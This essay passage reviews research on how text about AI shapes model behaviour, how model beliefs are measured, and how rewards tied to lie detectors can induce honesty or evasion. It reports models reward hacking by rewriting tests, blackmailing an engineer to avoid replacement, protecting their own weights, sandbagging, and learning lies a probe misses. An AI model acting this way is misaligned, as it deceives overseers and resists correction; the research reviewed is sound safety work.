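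In the first experiment, 41 percent of participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42 to 45 percent and about 15 percent. Across both, the mention of AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The supposed AI made no real predictions, so these participants lost a dollar, unlike the one-boxers in the philosophers' version, who get rich. In a third experiment with imaginary scenarios, such as a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI.

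In the last experiment, participants played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. The AI always predicted that some participants would take one box and that the others would take both. The predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because the participants adapted. Someone who looked only at the accuracy record would conclude that the forecaster had improved. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, though ordinary incentives explain much of the rise. Accuracy rose mainly among people for whom the AI always predicted two boxes. Their second box was always empty, so they had a good reason to start taking the certain dollar. Many real forecasts come true in a similar way. A bank's prediction that a customer will default can raise the customer's interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

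### Models that learn from text about AI

A language model is also a forecaster. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Some of those documents describe how AI systems behave or will behave. The finished model is itself an AI system, so it might come to behave as it learned to predict AI systems would. *Misaligned* behavior goes against what developers or users intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (Turner, 2025) named the fear that stories and warnings about such behavior could help produce it.

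Readers have raised this objection against the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that turn against their developers. The group replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that later training matters far more than pretraining. Anthropic's model Claude, for instance, seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about them. The group adds that one more story makes very little difference, and that companies can filter their training data if the danger proves real.

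Its main evidence was a January 2025 experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers generated documents that described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it, without showing examples of the behavior. They then further trained several models on one set or the other. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after the first set and fell to 3.5 percent after the second. In a smaller model, Haiku, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent after the first set and fell to 2.9 percent after the second. Realistic further training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behavior, such as rewriting the tests that grade the model's own code, but some milder effects remained.

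In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining directly by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third was trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems chose misaligned actions, and the fourth on ordinary text plus artificial documents in which they chose aligned ones. The artificial documents made up about 1 percent of the text in each case. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations and asked which of two actions an AI assistant would take. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

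| Training text | Situations covered by the artificial documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples were nearly self-fulfilling, since the AI systems in them never chose the misaligned action and the model trained on them rarely did. The bad examples were much less so. Although the AI systems in them always chose the misaligned action, the model trained on them did so only 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance, and the examples had no effect in new situations. The filtered model is better evidence for the original fear, since removing ordinary discussion of AI from its training data cut misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points.

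All four models then received the same further training as assistants. When a prompt asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model (9 percent of the time versus 34 percent). Oddly, the model that had read the bad examples now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behavior clearly may be easier to train out of it. Their models were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

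OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports an attempt to repeat the effect in a stronger model. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the good or bad documents, then trained them to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On questions like those in the documents, the copies differed in the expected direction, though by less than before. On more realistic tests, in which the models chatted with users or carried out tasks, there was no consistent difference. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad AI behaved better. In the chat tests, both copies did at least as well as a model trained on neither set, so simply making the subject prominent may have helped.

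Anthropic had more success with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why an earlier Claude model would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being replaced. The researchers suspected that when safety training didn't cover a situation, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. They trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AI characters. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents about principles lasted through further training by trial and error.

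The two results can both be right. OpenAI's documents showed AI systems choosing the good or bad option in particular scenarios, while Anthropic's explained a character and the reasons for its choices. Anthropic's later training also rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. The predictions about AI in a text may matter less than whether the model applies the description to itself and whether later training reinforces the behavior it describes.

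*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) supports the first half of this. The researchers trained models on statements about what they are, with no mention of preferences or actions. For example, some statements said that a model is its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and others that it is a single running instance. Models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject operations that would end those weights, and models that learned to identify with a single instance became 52 points more likely to protect it. They didn't become more protective in general, and often became more willing to accept changes to things they no longer identified with.

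Text about users can have similar effects. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on sets of documents that differed only in their claims about why people use AI. The copy trained on claims that users mostly want to exploit others attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other copies. They warn of a feedback loop, because companies publish reports on how people use AI and later models learn from those reports. Their experiment covers the step from the reports to the model. A loop would also require users to respond to a suspicious model by behaving worse.

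### Models that predict themselves

Developers could avoid some of this by asking a model how it will behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared 12 models' predictions about themselves with their behavior in nine sets of tests, including how often they gave up a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. When they could see the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But the same models' answers about capable AI agents in general predicted each model's behavior just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models seem to predict their own behavior from a general theory of how AI systems behave, with a bias towards flattering answers.

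Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behavior. The models got better at predicting the recorded behavior, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before the training. Someone could measure the new behavior, train the model on the new record, and repeat. The predictions and the behavior might then converge, as they do when the chance is 0.3 + 0.25*p*, or the predictions might keep failing to match the behavior, as they do in the intensive care unit.

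## What happens when an AI system is rewarded for its measured beliefs?

The mind readers in the earlier examples know exactly what people believe, but developers who want to reward an AI system for its beliefs have to measure them first. They can try asking the model how confident it is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they can also look at the probability it gives to the words of its answer. Or they can train a probe to estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activity.

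Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried all of these on one model, which they had trained to answer questions that require combining facts from several passages. It got 63 percent right. The table shows how well each measure fitted the model's results. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence. Separation is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

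| Measure | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 |

A model would get the same figures for stated confidence by claiming to be certain every time. The word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better, but they are nearly as overconfident. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the next words are almost certain by the time it writes the answer out. The word probabilities then measure how likely the model is to write that answer, which is different from how likely the answer is to be right. The probe is much better calibrated but hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, like the forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day.

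So the three measures can yield different levels of confidence for the same model and the same answers. A developer who rewards a model according to one measure may not be rewarding what the others measure, and it isn't obvious that any of them measures belief.

### When does a reading count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on language models. If a payment follows a proper scoring rule, a person who wants money does best to report their actual credence. We can promise a model the same payment, but it can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can record all of a model's internal activity, change any part of it, and run the model again from exactly the same starting point, which they can't do with people. Herrmann and Levinstein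 therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model. They compare a probe to a brain scan of someone who is thinking about a claim.

Some sceptics say that language models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favored reproduction, not true belief, but people keep track of the truth because it helps them survive. A model may likewise keep track of which sentences are true because that helps it predict text. Whether any model does so is an open question. They propose four requirements for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

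- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings respect logic and meaning. "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same reading if we swap its halves, and its negation should get the opposite one.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it produces its output. Suppose researchers alter a model's internal activity so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false. If the altered state was a belief, the model should start giving worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

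A probe can be accurate without detecting truth itself, because many other properties correlate with truth. Earlier researchers had trained probes that were right about more than 80 percent of simple factual statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes were evidently detecting something that correlated with truth only in the original statements. Even a probe that handles negation might be detecting whether a claim is easy to verify online, or whether most Westerners believe it.

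Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough either, though, since the sentences true in a novel can be as coherent as those true in fact. There is also some evidence against uniformity. In one study that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, the internal pattern for truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

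Use is the most important criterion for telling a belief from a mere report. An internal state that never affected what a model did would be like the garage owner's claim to have a dragon, which doesn't affect what he expects to find. But use is hard to test, because a belief's effect depends on what else is happening in the model. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one may both rely on the same true belief and give opposite answers.

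### Detecting lies

Developers want to measure beliefs largely to detect lies, which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They instructed the models to lie about trivia questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly. One detector was another AI model that read the first model's written reasoning. Another checked for unusual patterns in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after each statement. The other two were probes that read the model's internal activity, one during the statement itself and the other as the model answered the question "did you lie?" All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

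The results were much worse for 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something. One acted on the belief that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The table gives the detectors' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies they caught and the share of honest statements they passed), on which guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
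|---|---|---|
| Probe during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The AI model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82 on trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases in which the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning. They did this to confirm that the belief existed.

That need makes every lie detector hard to validate. Researchers can't score a detector without a set of known lies, and they can't know that a statement is a lie unless they already know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give several examples of the problem. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be trying to mislead Alice or may only have acquired a reflex. They compare it to a dog that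 whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out, which may be trying to fool its owner or may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A model told to play a liar may be acting. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so that its false statements are sincere.

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. They also rechecked a well-known probe whose designers had reported that it detected at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest statements. After they corrected a discrepancy in how the published code set the threshold, the probe detected 73 percent of lies.

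They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of many tools in an investigation, but can't yet make anyone 95 percent sure that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. A developer who used such a detector to assign rewards would often reward the wrong thing. Stated confidence is much easier to reward, because the developer only has to compare it with whether the answer was right.

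### Grades that reward guessing

Most developers give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, regardless of its confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is one reason models state falsehoods so confidently. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with even a 10 percent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. On a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which favors models that guess.

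Kalai and colleagues propose to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *L* and declining earns nothing, then answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above

*L*/(1 + *L*)

A penalty of 3, for example, gives a threshold of 0.75. This is James's threshold for belief, *E*/(*T* + *E*), with *T* equal to 1, except that whoever asks the question decides how to weigh truth against error.

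When the scheme was tested on four leading models from 2025, using 4,326 factual questions, the models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better to decline every question.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A developer can get more information by asking the model for both an answer and a confidence, and scoring the confidence by squared-error loss. Suppose the answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *c*. As in the case of rain, the expected loss is

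*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

For any given answer, the model does best to state *p*. But unlike a weather forecaster, the model also chooses what it is forecasting. If its best answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, giving that answer and stating a confidence of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24. If it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, its loss is 0. Like the newspaper's AI that announces a bank run, it scores better by making the outcome more predictable. Its stated confidence is honest, since the answer is certainly wrong, but the answer is useless.

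Damani and colleagues solve this by adding one point for a correct answer. The expected reward is then

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns an average reward of *p*². An answer with a 0.6 chance earns 0.36, one with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09, and nonsense earns 0. The average reward rises with *p*, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to state how likely it is.

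The point for correctness has to be large enough compared with the loss. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which combinations are safe. If the developer multiplies the loss by *k*, honest confidence earns

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*)

When *k* is 1 or less, an answer that is more likely to be correct never earns less. When *k* is 2, the reward is negative for any *p* between 0 and ½, so a model whose best answer is probably wrong would do better to write nonsense. The logarithmic rule, another common proper scoring rule, has no upper limit on its penalty for confident errors. With that rule, no fixed number of points for correctness removes the problem completely.

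Tan and colleagues trained copies of a small model (3 billion parameters) on different rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to a set of questions about passages of text. Some questions came without passages needed to answer them.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Squared-error loss only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
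| Correctness minus twice the loss | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness minus the loss | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

Models trained on a reward that permitted this strategy sometimes gave up, answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under the doubled loss, the model lost more than half of its correct answers to hard questions but only about a sixth of those to easy ones. The formula predicts this pattern, because a model gains from giving up only when it is probably wrong. But with the same doubled loss, accuracy fell almost to zero at every level of difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another. We can use the formula to work out what a reward favors, but not how far a particular model will move in that direction during training.

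Training on correctness minus the loss can improve calibration a lot. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.03 on the questions about passages, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1 percent compared with 63.0. On mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, again with little difference in accuracy. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the same reward and also draws on the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

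The improvement carries over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the original model had an average calibration error of 0.40. Training on correctness alone raised this to 0.46, and training on the combined reward lowered it to 0.21, which is still large. The model's confidences also weren't fully coherent. When Damani and colleagues had it answer the same question on an unfamiliar subject several times, its confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 1.

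It is hard to say whether this training changes what models believe or only what they report, as it was with the people paid for accurate answers about inflation. The word probabilities suggest that much of the change is in what models report. Even the model trained only on correctness gave higher word probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones, with a separation of 0.72, but its stated confidence did not reflect this difference. After training on the combined reward, the separation for stated confidence was 0.69, so the model may have learned to report a difference that was already present in its word probabilities.

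However, the model trained on the combined reward also learned to write a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence, and this could change a belief. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. But asking the other model to write an analysis only lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

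### Rewarding agreement with a detector

A developer can check a model's stated confidence against the right answers only when the developer knows those answers. Otherwise, the developer can reward the model when a detector finds no conflict between the model's statements and its beliefs. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) gives an example of how such a reward could go wrong. An AI system in an entertainment app has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. If the system at first denies it, rewarding agreement between its statements and its beliefs could have any of three results.

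| Result of training | Statement | Belief | Detector's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model becomes honest | There was an incident | There was an incident | There was an incident |
| The belief shifts | There was no incident | There was no incident | There was no incident |
| The measurement stops tracking the belief | There was no incident | There was an incident | There was no incident |

The statement agrees with the reading in every row, so the model always earns the reward. Someone who knows about the incident can recognize the honest model. But someone who sees only the statements and the readings can't tell whether a model that denies the incident believes its denial or knows it is false. The difference could matter a great deal, because a model that believes its denial may see no need to repair the content filter, whereas one that is hiding what it knows can take the incident into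 account in everything else it does.

Training can shift a model's beliefs without the model deciding to believe anything, because it changes the model directly, as a hypnotist might change a person. So the difficulty people have in believing things for money doesn't protect a model from such a shift.

Cundy and Gleave tested when training with a detector leads to honesty. They made 65,000 examples like the one about the app, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They used 5 percent of the examples to train a probe on the internal activity of a model with 8 billion parameters, and the probe then helped to grade the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the probe caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. These scores represent a company whose ordinary raters prefer a pleasing lie to an awkward truth, but whose experts review any answer that the probe flags. Cundy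 and Gleave turned the scores into simulated preferences between answers, trained models on those preferences, and counted how often the models contradicted the information they had.

Suppose the probe catches a share *d* of lies, and a model can't tell which of its lies the probe will catch. A lie is then worth, on average,

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*

The reward for telling the truth is 1, so lying has a higher expected reward only if the probe detects less than a third of lies. A probe that detects 70 percent should be more than good enough, since the average reward for a lie is then −0.1.

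In the experiment, models that learned from their own attempts gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time when the probe caught less than about 70 to 75 percent of lies. These models had learned to tell lies that the probe missed. Each such lie earns a reward of 2, regardless of how many others the probe would catch. The share of deceptive answers was 93 percent with a probe that caught 57 percent of lies, but only 8 percent with one that caught 95 percent.

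Two other conditions favored honesty. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers, and so got no feedback on their own attempts, lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic catch rates. With a probe that caught about 70 percent of lies, lying fell towards zero when Cundy and Gleave strongly penalized departures from the starting model, which was already fairly honest. They recommend using these methods together with a probe that catches more than 90 percent of lies. They also advise developers to keep a second detector out of training and use it to check whether a model has adapted to the first.

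The probe caught about 91 percent of lies when its threshold let it flag 1 percent of honest answers, but only about 68 percent when the threshold let it flag 0.1 percent. Every false alarm takes up an expert's time, so a company that wants to save money has a reason to choose the less sensitive setting. Cundy and Gleave found that training at that setting could produce deceptive models.

It isn't clear how far the figures apply to stronger models. Probes were more accurate on the larger models that Cundy and Gleave tested, which would help catch lies. But more capable models may need fewer examples to learn which lies go unnoticed. When Cundy and Gleave gave the training process a more accurate model of the grades, deception generally increased.

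The experiment also doesn't show whether any model came to believe its false answers. The probe read only the original model, so the models in training were rewarded for giving answers the probe had graded well, not for their own measured beliefs. To find out whether a belief had shifted, researchers would need to examine the trained model with a method that wasn't used to train it. They would also have to show that this method reads the belief correctly, which is the problem Cooney and colleagues describe.

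### Beliefs installed because they are useful

Developers can also change a model's beliefs on purpose by generating documents that treat a claim as true and training the model on them, as Hu, Wright and colleagues did with documents about reward hacking. A developer could choose a claim entirely for its effects. For example, they might train a model to believe that an inspector reads every conversation, in the hope that it would behave better. Cleanthes recommended belief in an afterlife for much the same reason.

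Unlike Pascal's convert, who knows that he has no evidence for his new belief, a model that has read thousands of documents about the inspector would have plenty of evidence, although all of it is fake. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people who control a model's training data can play the part of Descartes's demon, who deceives his victim about everything. Herrmann and Levinstein normally test whether beliefs are accurate, because accuracy is easier to check than reasonableness. But they suggest that for models trained on artificial data, it may be better to ask whether the beliefs are reasonable given that data. By that standard, an evidentialist need not object to the model's belief in the inspector, but could still object to what the developer did.

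Training might also affect only what the model writes. Suppose the documents place the tomb of Augustus in Stockholm. The model may answer "Stockholm" when asked where the tomb is, yet send a traveler who wants to see it to Rome. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements suggest several tests of how far the model's beliefs have changed. Researchers could ask about the tomb in different words, or ask whether the claim that it is *not* in Stockholm is true. They could have the model plan a trip without mentioning the documents. They could also check whether a probe trained on unrelated facts classifies the claim as true. Finally, they could check what happens to the model's beliefs about Roman history, since the man who wanted to believe that his drowned son was alive would have had to give up many other beliefs too.

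Cooney and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the models they had trained to hide something, but they installed the beliefs differently. First they instructed a model to treat the user as, for example, a woman, and to deny knowing this. Then they collected its responses to about 2,000 questions, edited them lightly, and trained the model on them without the instruction. The trained model would deny knowing the user's gender. To test whether it still relied on the belief, they gave it new tasks in which the belief was relevant but nobody mentioned it. One task was to translate a diary entry into French, in which "I went" is spelled differently when the speaker is a woman.

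One version of the model acted on the installed belief in 60 percent of these new cases, and a version built on a newer model did so in 78 percent. A score of 100 percent isn't a realistic target, because a model can often respond sensibly without using the belief. By comparison, a model that another group had trained to treat users as women still assumed they were men 23 percent of the time. Cooney and colleagues had also trained models to underperform on mathematics questions in English. These models reasoned about underperforming in 94 percent of new problems, including ones disguised as puzzles from a job interview.

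These results suggest that an installed belief can extend well beyond the sentences used in training. But a belief about the user's gender is easy to accept because the model usually has no evidence about it, whereas the claim about Stockholm would conflict with much of what the model had read. Smith and colleagues' point about prompts also makes testing harder. If the context can change what a model believes, it may sincerely place the tomb in Stockholm in one conversation and in Rome in the next, and a test in only one of those contexts would not detect the change.

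### Payments based on brain scans

Economists have tried a similar reward on people. A town might want to build a park and charge residents according to how much each values it. Each resident then has a reason to claim not to care about the park and let the neighbors pay. Economists had shown that if the town doesn't know what the park is worth to each resident, no scheme can always make the best decision for the group while charging nobody more than they benefit. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) got around this result in the laboratory by using brain scans to estimate what people valued.

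Participants stated how much they valued a good while a scanner recorded their brain activity, and software looked for patterns that indicated a high or low value. Reason's *A Solution to the Free Rider Problem* reports that participants paid a lower tax if their statement matched the scan. The readings gave some information about what people valued, but Medical Xpress (2009) describes them as noisy and imprecise.

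An imprecise reading can be good enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the scan is right 60 percent of the time, and that the tax is $5 after a match and $15 after a mismatch. Someone who tells the truth expects to pay

0.6 × $5 + 0.4 × $15 = $9

while someone who lies expects to pay

0.4 × $5 + 0.6 × $15 = $11

Telling the truth is therefore the better choice, even though the honest person pays the higher tax four times out of ten. The participants seem to have understood this, since the Kurzweil Library's *Scientists Develop Novel Use Of Neurotechnology To Solve Classic Social Problem* (2009) reports that they told the truth 98 percent of the time.

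In this example, a scan that is right 60 percent of the time makes honesty the better choice, whereas Cundy and Gleave's models could end up lying almost constantly against a probe that caught about 70 percent of lies. The results differ because a person in the scanner cannot know when the reading will be wrong, so every lie carries the same risk. The models learned from feedback on a very large number of their own answers, and the lies that remained were the ones the probe missed. People might also learn to beat the scanner if they could practice for long enough. Ian Krajbich, quoted in Reason, says the signal is more accurate when participants cooperate, which suggests they have some influence over it.

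The scan also measured what people wanted rather than what they believed, so there was no fact about the world to check it against. If the tax rose with the value the scanner detected, residents who stopped caring about the park would pay less without lying. People are unlikely to stop caring during an hour in a laboratory, but a town that taxed them this way for years would give them a reason to like parks less, and it couldn't tell from the scans whether they had always felt that way.
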